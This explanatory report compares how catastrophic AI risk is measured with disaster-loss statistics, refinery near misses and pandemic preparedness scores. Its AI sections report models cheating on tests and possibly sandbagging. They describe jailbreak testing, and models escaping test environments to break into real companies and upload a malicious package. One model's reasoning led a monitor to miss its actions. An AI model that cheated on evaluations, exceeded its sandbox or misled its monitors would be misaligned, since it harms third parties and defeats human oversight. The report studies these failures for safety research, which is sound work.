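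Cheating also distorts the results, because a model that finds the answer on the test computer instead of solving the problem gets a score that is too high. In July 2026 AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. The news site Forkast reports that Sol cheated more than any other public model tested in the same way by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. METR therefore had to decide whether to count the runs in which Sol cheated as failures when it estimated how long a task the model could complete.

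These problems affect the time needed to find a jailbreak less than they affect most other measures of safety. A successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, even if the request looked like a test, but a failed attempt is harder to interpret because the model might have refused for that reason. In the formula above, sandbagging would mainly lead testers to underestimate h, the help a model could give someone who got past its safeguards.

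### Tests by developers and tests by outsiders

Developers run far more tests than anyone else, and they know their own systems best. But they choose what to test and what to publish, and a good result helps them sell the product. The table compares what different testers found in OpenAI's 2026 models.

| Model | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, using an automated search | The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10 percent of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs |
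| GPT-5.6 | Four private firms | OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | New jailbreaks that gave help with hacking, which it then worked to fix |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | No jailbreak serious enough to meet the test's criteria |

For GPT-5.6, the comparison favours outside testing. OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end AI chip to look for universal jailbreaks. The fall from 10 percent to zero applied to one jailbreak that OpenAI already knew about, and AISI's experts found others. A reader who saw only that fall might have thought the safeguards were close to unbreakable.

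For Astra, OpenAI's own staff found jailbreaks, but the private firms found none that counted. This may be because OpenAI's testers could see more of the system, including the model's reasoning. The firms' jailbreaks also counted only if they left the model's hacking ability intact. Independence does not help much if the tester has less time or information. OpenAI's account of the Astra jailbreak tests does not include a round by AISI, so there is no result to compare with the one from July.

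Developers' figures can be accurate and still exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 97.3 percent of a set of high-risk biology requests, while Sol refused 5.8 percent. But the requests came from attacker models that OpenAI had told to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI explains this, and it wrote half of the requests with an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. The 97.3 percent figure is therefore fairly good evidence about Astra, but the difference between the two models is much weaker evidence of improvement.

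Developers may also decide which failures are serious. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It has been drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with partner organisations. Such a scale could be more useful than counting hours, since a jailbreak that produces one mildly harmful answer matters less than one that gets the model to answer any harmful request. But outsiders should be able to apply the scale and get the same rating.

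Outside testers still need the developer's permission for the most useful kinds of access. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity to test the model, including a version without the usual refusals. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for only two of its three days of testing. AISI didn't have time to finish testing how well monitors could catch Astra during longer tasks. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation from the companies it tests, whereas Gavi could require household surveys as a condition of its funding.

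This may be one reason AISI's trends report doesn't name models or companies. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to let testers in. But it also prevents customers and legislators from knowing which company's safeguards took 10 minutes to break, so that company is under less pressure to improve them.

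## From counting disaster plans to counting disaster losses

AISI measures how long its attacks on safeguards take because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevents. Governments can count the deaths and ruined homes from earthquakes, floods and storms, which makes their preparations easier to evaluate. Yet from 2005 to 2015 the United Nations tracked progress mainly by asking governments what policies they had.

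In 2005, governments meeting in Japan agreed on the Hyogo Framework for Action, which aimed to reduce disaster losses substantially within ten years. Governments assessed themselves every two years on 22 core indicators. *Implementation of the Sendai Framework and Disaster Risk-informed Sustainable Development*, part of a 2019 assessment by the UN's disaster office (then UNISDR, now UNDRR), describes these indicators as principally about policy. The number of countries reporting rose from 61 in the first round, which began in 2007, to 105 in the second, then fell to 101 in the third and 95 in the last. About 80 percent of countries reported at least once, but only a little over half did so in the best round.

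Even complete reporting would not have shown whether the risk was falling. As Ishigaki and Mochizuki (2014) explain in *Post-2015 Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, the system recorded whether a country had adopted a new building code, but not whether builders put up stronger buildings or whether fewer of them collapsed. It also gave little information about new risks, such as a city spreading onto a flood plain. Because governments judged themselves, nobody could compare results across countries. Some countries with very little disaster risk reported significant progress, while some in great danger reported only minor progress. The countries in great danger may have been more honest, or have had more left to do.

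### Seven targets

In 2015, governments replaced the Hyogo Framework with the Sendai Framework, which runs to 2030 and has seven targets and 38 indicators. UNDRR's *Risk reduction across the 2030 Agenda* lists them all. The table sorts the targets by their level in the results chain.

| Target | What it measures | Indicators | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dead and missing people per 100,000 population | 3 | Impact |
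| B | People who are hurt or ill, or whose homes or livelihoods are damaged or destroyed | 5 | Impact |
| C | Direct economic loss relative to global GDP | 6 | Impact |
| D | Damage to clinics, schools and other critical infrastructure, and interruptions to basic services | 8 | Outcome |
| E | Countries and local governments with a strategy for reducing disaster risk | 2 | Output |
| F | Aid money and programmes for developing countries | 8 | Input |
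| G | Early warning systems and public information about risks | 6 | Mostly output |

The UN calls the first four targets outcomes, but A to C are closer to impact because fewer deaths and smaller losses are the final benefits of disaster work. One indicator under target G, the share of people at risk who leave after a warning, is an outcome. A country with an excellent warning system can still do badly on this indicator if people don't trust the warnings.

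Twenty-two of the 38 indicators now concern losses, whereas the Hyogo system had no loss indicators. This change required data that governments didn't have. When the UN asked countries whether they could report on all 38, none said they could. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics* (2026) shows that 176 countries had reported something by October 2025, but only 87 had reported on all seven targets.

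Some measures still rely on self-assessment. Under target E, officials score their own national strategy against ten criteria, and UNDRR admits that they can be optimistic or pessimistic.

Between 2015 and 2026, the number of countries reporting a national disaster strategy rose from 56 to 151. Early warning systems also spread, from 55 countries to 136, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). But as of April, 128 countries had such systems, and 62 of them rated the effectiveness of their own as limited to moderate.

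The trend in losses is more mixed. Disasters killed an average of 2.12 people per 100,000 a year in 2005–2014 and 0.75 in 2016–2025, a fall of 65 percent. Over the same periods, the number of people affected doubled, from 1,227 to 2,449 per 100,000. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) interprets this as countries getting better at saving lives while more people are exposed to disasters. That may be right, but the fall in deaths is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

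### How luck can look like progress

Disaster deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events account for much of the total. *The human cost of disasters*, a United Nations report on 2000–2019, counts 7,348 disasters. The ten deadliest caused 76 percent of the deaths.

The years 2005–2015, the baseline for the Sendai Framework's mortality target, show how much this matters. Guha-Sapir, Hoyois and Below (2016), in *Annual Disaster Statistical Review 2015*, give an average of 76,416 deaths a year for 2005–2014 and a total of 22,765 for 2015, or about 787,000 deaths in eleven years. The table removes the deadliest disasters one at a time.

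| Disaster removed | Deaths it caused | Yearly average without it and those above |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 71,500 |
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | 222,570 | 51,300 |
| Cyclone Nargis, Myanmar, 2008 | 138,366 | 38,700 |
| Earthquake in China, 2008 | 87,476 | 30,800 |
| Earthquake in Pakistan, 2005 | 73,338 | 24,100 |
| Heatwave in Russia, 2010 | 55,736 | 19,000 |

Five disasters out of roughly 4,200 account for nearly three-quarters of the deaths. A typical year therefore has far fewer deaths than the average, and can look like a success for that reason alone. Deaths in 2015 were 70 percent below the average for the previous decade, but above that decade's average when its five worst events are excluded.

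The choice of years can reverse the trend. An earlier study, described in PreventionWeb's *The human cost of natural disasters*, found that death rates had risen, to more than 99,700 deaths a year in 2004–2013. The average for 2005–2014 is 76,416. Almost all of the difference comes from the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed about 226,000 people, or 22,600 a year over ten years. UNISDR also found that the trend in deaths since 1990 was not statistically significant and changed with the period chosen.

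Three disasters killed more than 100,000 people each between 2000 and 2019, an average of 1.5 per decade. If such disasters strike independently and the danger stays constant, the chance of a decade without one is exp(−1.5), or about 22 percent. The UN's baseline decade, 2005–2014, had two, and there has been none since. By the UN's count, average deaths fell from 88,185 a year in that decade to 41,023 in 2015–2024. If the UN's baseline figure includes the Haiti earthquake and Cyclone Nargis at the tolls in the table, those two disasters account for about three-quarters of the fall.

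Progress may account for more than the other quarter. Storm deaths are a good example because forecasters can see storms coming. They fell from 184,237 in the decade before 2015 to 36,652 in 2015–2025, according to SpaceDaily, and a climate scientist at the reinsurer Munich Re credited early warning systems with protecting lives. Without Nargis, the earlier figure is about 46,000 and most of the fall disappears. But warnings and shelters are meant for storms like Nargis, so leaving it out could hide their main benefit. A better test would compare storms of similar strength that hit similar numbers of people before and after a country improved its warnings.

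The official baseline has also changed. The United Nations' *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* (2024) put deaths in 2005–2014 at 1.62 per 100,000, a figure since revised to 2.12. Measured from 1.62, the fall to 0.75 would be 54 percent instead of 65. Late reporting by Haiti could explain most of the revision, because Haiti was missing from the UN's sample in 2019 and its earthquake alone would add about 0.5 to the baseline rate.

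Disaster databases miss some deaths altogether. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), the yearly summary of a disaster database at the University of Louvain in Belgium, counts 16,607 deaths for 2025. It warns that many heat deaths are not yet included, and cites a provisional estimate of 16,469 heat deaths in European cities that summer, nearly as many as its total for the world. Most recorded heat deaths are in Europe, probably because Europe keeps better records. If another country starts to count heat deaths properly, its recorded deaths will rise and it will seem more dangerous than before, even if the heat is killing no more people.

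The largest deliberate omission from the official figures is COVID-19, even though the Sendai Framework covers biological hazards. Including even the roughly seven million confirmed deaths would turn the 65 percent fall into a steep rise.

The mortality target compares 2020–2030 with 2005–2015, so one very large earthquake before the end of 2030 could still change the result.

### Estimating losses that have not happened yet

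Experts foresaw much of this at a 2014 meeting in Austria, where some told the UN that loss records are often incomplete and that disasters happen too irregularly for losses to track progress. They suggested focusing on risk instead. Ishigaki and Mochizuki recorded the advice, but most of the Sendai targets were still about losses.

One way to track disaster risk is to measure exposure and vulnerability. Exposure is how many people and buildings a hazard could strike, and vulnerability is how badly they would suffer if it did. A government can count the homes on a flood plain every year, or inspect a sample of schools to see whether they would survive an earthquake, without waiting for either disaster. The inspections would also answer the question that Hyogo's building-code indicator left open.

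The other way is to combine everything into an expected annual loss. Engineers and insurers use records and physical models to simulate thousands of years of possible storms or earthquakes, then estimate the damage each would do to the people and buildings that are there today. In its simplest form,

expected annual loss = sum over all events of (chance per year × loss if it happens)

Take an invented coastal city that builds storm shelters.

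| Storm | Chance per year | Deaths without shelters | Deaths with shelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 in 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Severe | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Extreme | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **72** | **32** |

The shelters cut expected deaths by more than half. But there is about a 90 percent chance that the next ten years bring no severe or extreme storm, in which case the death count would show no benefit. A city that judged the shelters only by the death count might well stop paying for them.

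The method is weak because its result depends most on the rarest event, which is also the hardest to check. If the extreme storm comes once in 500 years instead of once in 1,000, expected deaths without shelters are 122 a year, not 72. The estimated percentage reduction from the shelters barely changes, rising from 56 to 57 percent. But that estimate assumes the shelters work in an extreme storm. If the storm would flood them and kill 50,000 people anyway, expected deaths fall only from 72 to 62 a year.

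Loss counts are harder to dispute than model estimates, and they are more informative when events are common. UNISDR reports that databases covering 104 countries now include many small and medium-sized disasters, and their totals depend much less on luck. A fall in deaths from ordinary floods is fairly good evidence that people are safer from such floods, but weak evidence about the next big earthquake.

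Still, the Sendai indicators don't match the framework's goal, which is to prevent new disaster risk and reduce existing risk. None of the 38 directly measures how many people live in dangerous places or how strong their houses are. In the same 2024 report that announced the fall in deaths, the Secretary-General warned that the world was creating risk faster than it was reducing it. Both statements can be true, but the mortality figures alone don't show the growth in risk. Scoop's *UN Endorses First-Ever Global Statistical Framework To Measure Disaster Risk And Impacts* describes a new set of common statistics that includes exposure, vulnerability and the capacity to cope, so later figures may cover some of what the Sendai indicators miss.

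### What carries over to AI

Counting the AI developers that have published safety frameworks is like counting building codes. It is more useful to ask whether a developer has ever delayed a model or repaired a safeguard because of its framework. Self-assessments can mislead here too. If a company whose models can do little harm truthfully reported that it had met every commitment, while one with far more dangerous models reported slow progress, the comparison would favour the wrong company.

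Exposure and vulnerability have rough equivalents for AI risk that people could measure now. For loss of control, exposure might be the number of power grids, laboratories and company networks where AI systems can act without a person's approval, and vulnerability might be how long operators need to shut such a system down. For biological attacks, vulnerability might include the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. These would only be proxies, but unlike a count of catastrophes, they can change in a year without one.

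An expected annual loss for AI would be much less reliable than one for storms. Modellers can test a storm model against thousands of past disasters, and the physics of wind stays the same. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, and the AI models that create the danger change every few months. Unlike storms, attackers also adapt to defences. If one AI model has strong safeguards, they will switch to another with weaker ones.

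The most important difference from catastrophic AI risk is that natural disasters recur. People elsewhere could study Haiti's earthquake, correct their estimates and build differently. Part of catastrophic AI risk is similar. If an AI-assisted attack killed 100,000 people, it would enter the records and the survivors could learn from it. But an irreversible loss of human control would leave no later years in which to measure anything. Analysts can remove the worst event from disaster averages as an exercise, but any record of AI harm that people are still free to read will lack the worst possible event. The few quiet years so far are therefore even less reassuring than the earlier calculation suggested, and the only loss record available is of smaller AI harms, which do recur.

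## Reports of AI incidents

Small AI failures are common, and several organisations count them. These counts could show whether catastrophic risk is rising or falling before any catastrophe happens, but only if they track how often AI systems actually fail and if small failures share causes with catastrophes.

### Who counts, and what they count

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. According to Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, reported incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had more than all of 2024. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that editors added another 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Of these, 27 were scams, 25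 were political influence operations, and 11 involved AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) or other cybersecurity misuse.

The OECD runs a larger monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories. It includes incidents, where an AI system led to harm such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. The monitor held about 18,935 entries in November 2026, about 1,300 more than eight weeks earlier. That is about 23 new entries a day, compared with fewer than two for the AI Incident Database.

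Governments have also begun to require developers to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

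California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. The requirement mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as one that could cause fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The public cannot request the reports (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and if it lists no incidents, the high threshold for reporting could be the reason.

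### Why a raw count misleads

The AI Incident Database grew by 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, by 109 in the next three months, and by 148 in the three after that. The last increase, of more than a third, partly reflects the addition of older incidents. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed AI-generated videos around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Of the first 122 incidents in the batch, only 41 are dated between May and July 2026, and one dates from 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat these clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

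Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that later additions change the totals for past years. The most recent year is therefore usually undercounted, and a fall in the latest figure may disappear once editors add the missing reports.

Automatic collection can also duplicate incidents and classify them inconsistently. In August 2026 the OECD's monitor had two entries for one event, in which a Meta model broke into another company's system. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes it as causing no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classifies it as harm to property. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices,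 so the decline isn't evidence that AI has become safer.

A better denominator is how much people use AI. For agents, this could be the total number of hours they work. Then

reports = agent-hours × incidents per hour × share of incidents reported

In this invented example, agents become safer while reports double.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 100 million | 200 million |
| True incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 1 |
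| True incidents | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected and reported | 10% | 20% |
| **Reports** | **20** | **40** |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Dividing by hours removes the false alarm but still hides the improvement, because better detection exactly offsets it. The same 40 reports could also mean that agents had become more dangerous. If only 5 percent of incidents led to a report in the second year, there were 800 incidents, or 4 per million hours, and the true rate doubled.

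Even the real improvement in the table may not lower the total risk, because agents work twice as many hours and there are still 200 incidents.

Nobody knows what share of incidents get reported, but two teams can estimate it by searching the same logs separately. Suppose one team finds 30 incidents, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20, or 60 percent, so its 30 incidents are probably about 60 percent of the total, which would be about 50. Together the teams found 38, so they missed about 12. This works only if the searches are independent. If both teams use the same AI model to read the logs, they will tend to miss the same incidents and think they have found nearly everything.

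### Models that broke into real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. Its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on the test.

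According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic then began searching its own records on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and published them on 30 July. In each, a model had been asked to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake by Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the internet open.

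One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. A third model broke into an unrelated company's system but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

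Meta confirmed a similar break-in on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular had informed Meta and called it exactly the same problem as Anthropic's. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but the public learned of Google's case only on 18 September, according to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Google's head of security engineering said that Gemini stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

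The known dates of the break-ins go back to January, but a chart of these cases by date of disclosure would show nothing until July and then a cluster. Most of them came to light because one disclosure led other people to look. The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. Google's case could count as one or three, and one of Anthropic's consists of four runs against the same company. Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's cases all came from Irregular's test environments, so someone counting causes might record them as a single failure.

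Anthropic's later searches show how looking harder can raise the count of incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records that also involved internet access. In August, while collecting files for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in those records, dating from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. A developer that had never searched, or had deleted its logs, would have reported fewer incidents than Anthropic and looked safer.

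These searches also show how hard it is to choose a denominator for an incident rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 43 per million, while seven out of 481 million is about 0.015 per million, almost 3,000 times lower. Most of the records in the larger set came from work where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The most useful denominator would be the hours models spent on hacking tasks with a route to the internet, but Anthropic has not published it.

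The severity of the incidents was also uncertain. In July, Anthropic thought they were closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour. By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and recklessly pursued their task. It was most worried about Mythos 5, which still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

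In July, Anthropic had also noted cautiously that only its newest model stopped by itself, which fitted the idea that more advanced models behave better. But when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5 percent of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run was probably luck.

Anthropic has since tested its models in simulated versions of these situations. The table gives the share of runs in which a model took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to leave its test environment during other coding work.

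| Model, from older to newer | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models are much better than Mythos 5 at both avoiding harmful actions and staying inside the test environment. They are somewhat worse than Opus 4.6 at the first and much better at the second. Anthropic is wary of ranking its models this precisely, partly because the situation was fake and the models that took harmful actions said they thought so.

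Even without a trend, the incidents show that models can attack real systems for many hours without their developers noticing. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The incidents also show that a monitor can miss the worst case. When Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through one of its monitoring systems, the system would have caught two but missed Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50 percent when it could not. If future models are more persuasive, monitors could detect a smaller share of incidents, and the count could fall too.

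California's reporting law covered little of this. The state said that the Hugging Face break-in was below the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and in November the state published its next steps towards mandatory standards. If California lowers the threshold, reports will rise even if nothing else changes. The state could keep the counts comparable by also publishing how many incidents meet the old threshold.

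### The refinery with a good injury record

Even a perfect count of small failures would be of little use if catastrophes have different causes. Industrial safety experts have argued about whether small and large accidents share causes since 1931, when the American insurance researcher Herbert Heinrich estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many companies concluded that preventing small accidents would also prevent disasters.

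On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's injury rate the year before had been well below the industry average.

BP then set up an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its 2007 report found that BP had wrongly taken improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were at low risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as slips and falls, which a company can reduce with handrails and better boots. Preventing an explosion depends on working gauges, valves and alarms, which can deteriorate while the injury rate improves.

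Most entries in the AI Incident Database resemble the slips and falls. If AI scams had halved between May and July 2026, the total would have been about 9 percent lower, but the drop would have provided almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system. The database also includes few events from before a model's release. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, listed only 2 percent of them as occurring before release, although the 2026 break-ins happened during tests.

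But the same refinery also provides a strong argument for recording near misses. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the vent system had released dangerous material eight times between 1994 and 2004. The tower's pressure and liquid level had been abnormally high in most of the 17 start-ups in the five years before the explosion. BP's managers were tracking a different number, and the company did not investigate those start-ups as near misses.

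In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The US government then created a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that any pilot can use. NASA cautions against using the number of reports to estimate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are mainly useful for finding hazards that people can fix.

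AI near misses can be useful in the same way. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents within three days, and Irregular has since corrected its test environments. After Meta's case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called in a letter for federal disclosure requirements before a more serious incident occurs. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want governments to receive enough information about serious incidents. They expect these incidents to become more frequent and more damaging as models improve.

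Near-miss reports have a weakness in AI that they don't have in refineries, because a model that was trying to escape human control might hide its attempts. Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents, but a record of visible failures could miss the most dangerous kind. A fall in reports could mean that models had become safer or better at hiding.

### What a useful record would include

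To help measure catastrophic risk, a series of incidents should cover events that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, such as a model leaving its test environment, acting against people's instructions to stop, or giving someone effective help with a weapon. Scams and false legal citations matter too, but they belong in a separate series. The table shows suggested details to record for each event, using the Mythos 5 case as an example.

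| Item | What to record | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The harm done, and the harm that was narrowly avoided | 15 systems ran the package; the model entered one company's database |
| Exposure | Hours that models worked in conditions where this could happen | Not published |
| Detection | Who found it, how, and how much they searched | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
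| Time to containment | Time until the harm stopped, and until the developer knew | The library removed the package within an hour; Anthropic found out only in its July search |
| Recurrence | Whether the same cause led to another event after a fix | Newer models still took harmful actions in simulations, but less often |

Exposure will be the hardest item to get, because developers may regard their agents' working hours as a trade secret. A regulator could collect the figures privately and publish only the rate. Developers that search less for incidents will otherwise have better records, so the regulator could also hide a few staged incidents in a developer's logs and count how many the developer finds. This would help to separate a fall in incidents from a fall in detection.

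Whether a known type of incident recurs after a fix is probably the best evidence of progress, because it concerns a single cause and the calculation is fairly simple. Suppose a type of escape used to happen twice per million agent-hours, and developers fix the cause. If the fix did nothing, we would expect six escapes in another 3 million hours of work under the same conditions, and the chance of seeing none would be exp(−6), or about 0.25 percent. If monitors catch only half of all escapes, we would expect to detect three, and the chance of detecting none would be about 5 percent. In either case, seeing no escapes would be good evidence that the fix worked. Agents could accumulate those hours within weeks, whereas a period without catastrophes might have to last decades to be as convincing.

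## Pandemic preparedness scores and what happened in COVID-19

A near-miss report shows one weakness at a time. Health officials have also tried to rate a whole country's readiness for an epidemic with a single score. Two such scores appeared after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. COVID-19 then tested both scores in almost every country at once, which rarely happens with measures of readiness for a catastrophe.

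### How the scores work

The Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which WHO has supported since 2016, is a voluntary review in which outside experts check a government's self-assessment. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes 49 JEE indicators in 19 areas, each scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The average score across the 96 countries in the study was 2.7.

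The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, developed the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, so the index needs no government's consent. The questions cover prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and a "risk environment" that includes politics, inequality and public trust. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average score in the first edition, published in October 2019, was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5.

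The two scores largely agree, with a correlation of 0.82 on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relationship and +1 means that two measures rise together perfectly. As with Anthropic's safety levels, this agreement suggests that the scores are reliable, but not that they are valid.

Donors and governments use the scores to decide which gaps to fund. A government is supposed to turn its JEE results into a national action plan, then look for money to carry it out. The Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, has a new metric that combines countries' capacities, hazards and vulnerability to direct money to those with high risk and high need. Grants for countries with weak capacities could give governments a reason to understate those capacities, whereas Gavi's payments encouraged them to overstate their results.

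In practice the scores have influenced spending less than this suggests. In *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025), the Independent Panel, an expert group set up to review the world's response to COVID-19, counted only nine countries known to be carrying out a national action plan. For *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026), the Panel's staff interviewed more than fifteen officials, academics and practitioners, several of whom had rarely or never seen an assessment change a budget.

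### More prepared countries, more deaths

In one of the first tests, Haider and colleagues expected countries with high scores to find their first COVID-19 case sooner and to have fewer deaths. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported a case. The 13 that the Index rated "most prepared" for detecting epidemics took a median of 26 days from the end of December to report their first case, and the two rated "least prepared" took 27. The number of infected air passengers a country was likely to receive from China mattered far more. With Nepal left out as an outlier, that risk explained about 63 percent of the variation in detection times. The medians exclude any country where the virus was spreading undetected, so they may make countries with poor surveillance look better than they were.

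Countries with higher scores had more reported COVID-19 deaths per million people, with a correlation of 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the JEE. After adjustment for other differences between countries, using deaths up to 1 July 2020, neither score predicted deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 percent more deaths.

That was only six months into a pandemic that lasted years. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries for longer. He chose neighbouring countries with similar age structures and fairly good data, so that differences in age and data quality would affect the comparison less.

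| Date | Correlation between Index score and reported death rate |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Goldschmidt compares them to castles that look strong because nobody has seriously attacked them. Several early studies praised Vietnam for doing well with a middling preparedness score. It mostly had single-digit daily case counts until April 2021, but had more than 13,000 cases a day by September.

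An evaluator would have concluded in July 2020 that preparedness was useless or worse, and at the end of 2021 that it worked very well, but could not have been sure either time. By July 2021 the Index had a correlation of −0.69 with excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. National income per person predicted the deaths in these countries about as well, with a correlation of −0.71.

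### Why the studies disagree

Timing explains part of the disagreement, but well-prepared countries look bad for two other reasons. They test more people and record causes of death better, so they count more of their COVID-19 deaths. They also tend to be rich and therefore have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both problems for 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which do not depend as much on doctors diagnosing the disease. They then calculated, for each country,

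comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from its age structure

The expected figure is the number of people who would have died if each age group had the same COVID-19 death rate as in the United States. A ratio below 1 means the country did better than the United States after adjusting for age. The table applies the method to two invented countries of 10 million people each, assuming American death rates of 1 per 1,000 people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 people 65 or older.

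| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 27,000 | 2,000 |
| Excess deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths for its age structure | 38,000 | 15,600 |
| **Comparative mortality ratio** | **0.79** | **1.28** |

The well-prepared country looks more than 13 times worse than the other country on reported deaths. It looks 1.5 times worse on excess deaths, and it did better after adjusting for age.

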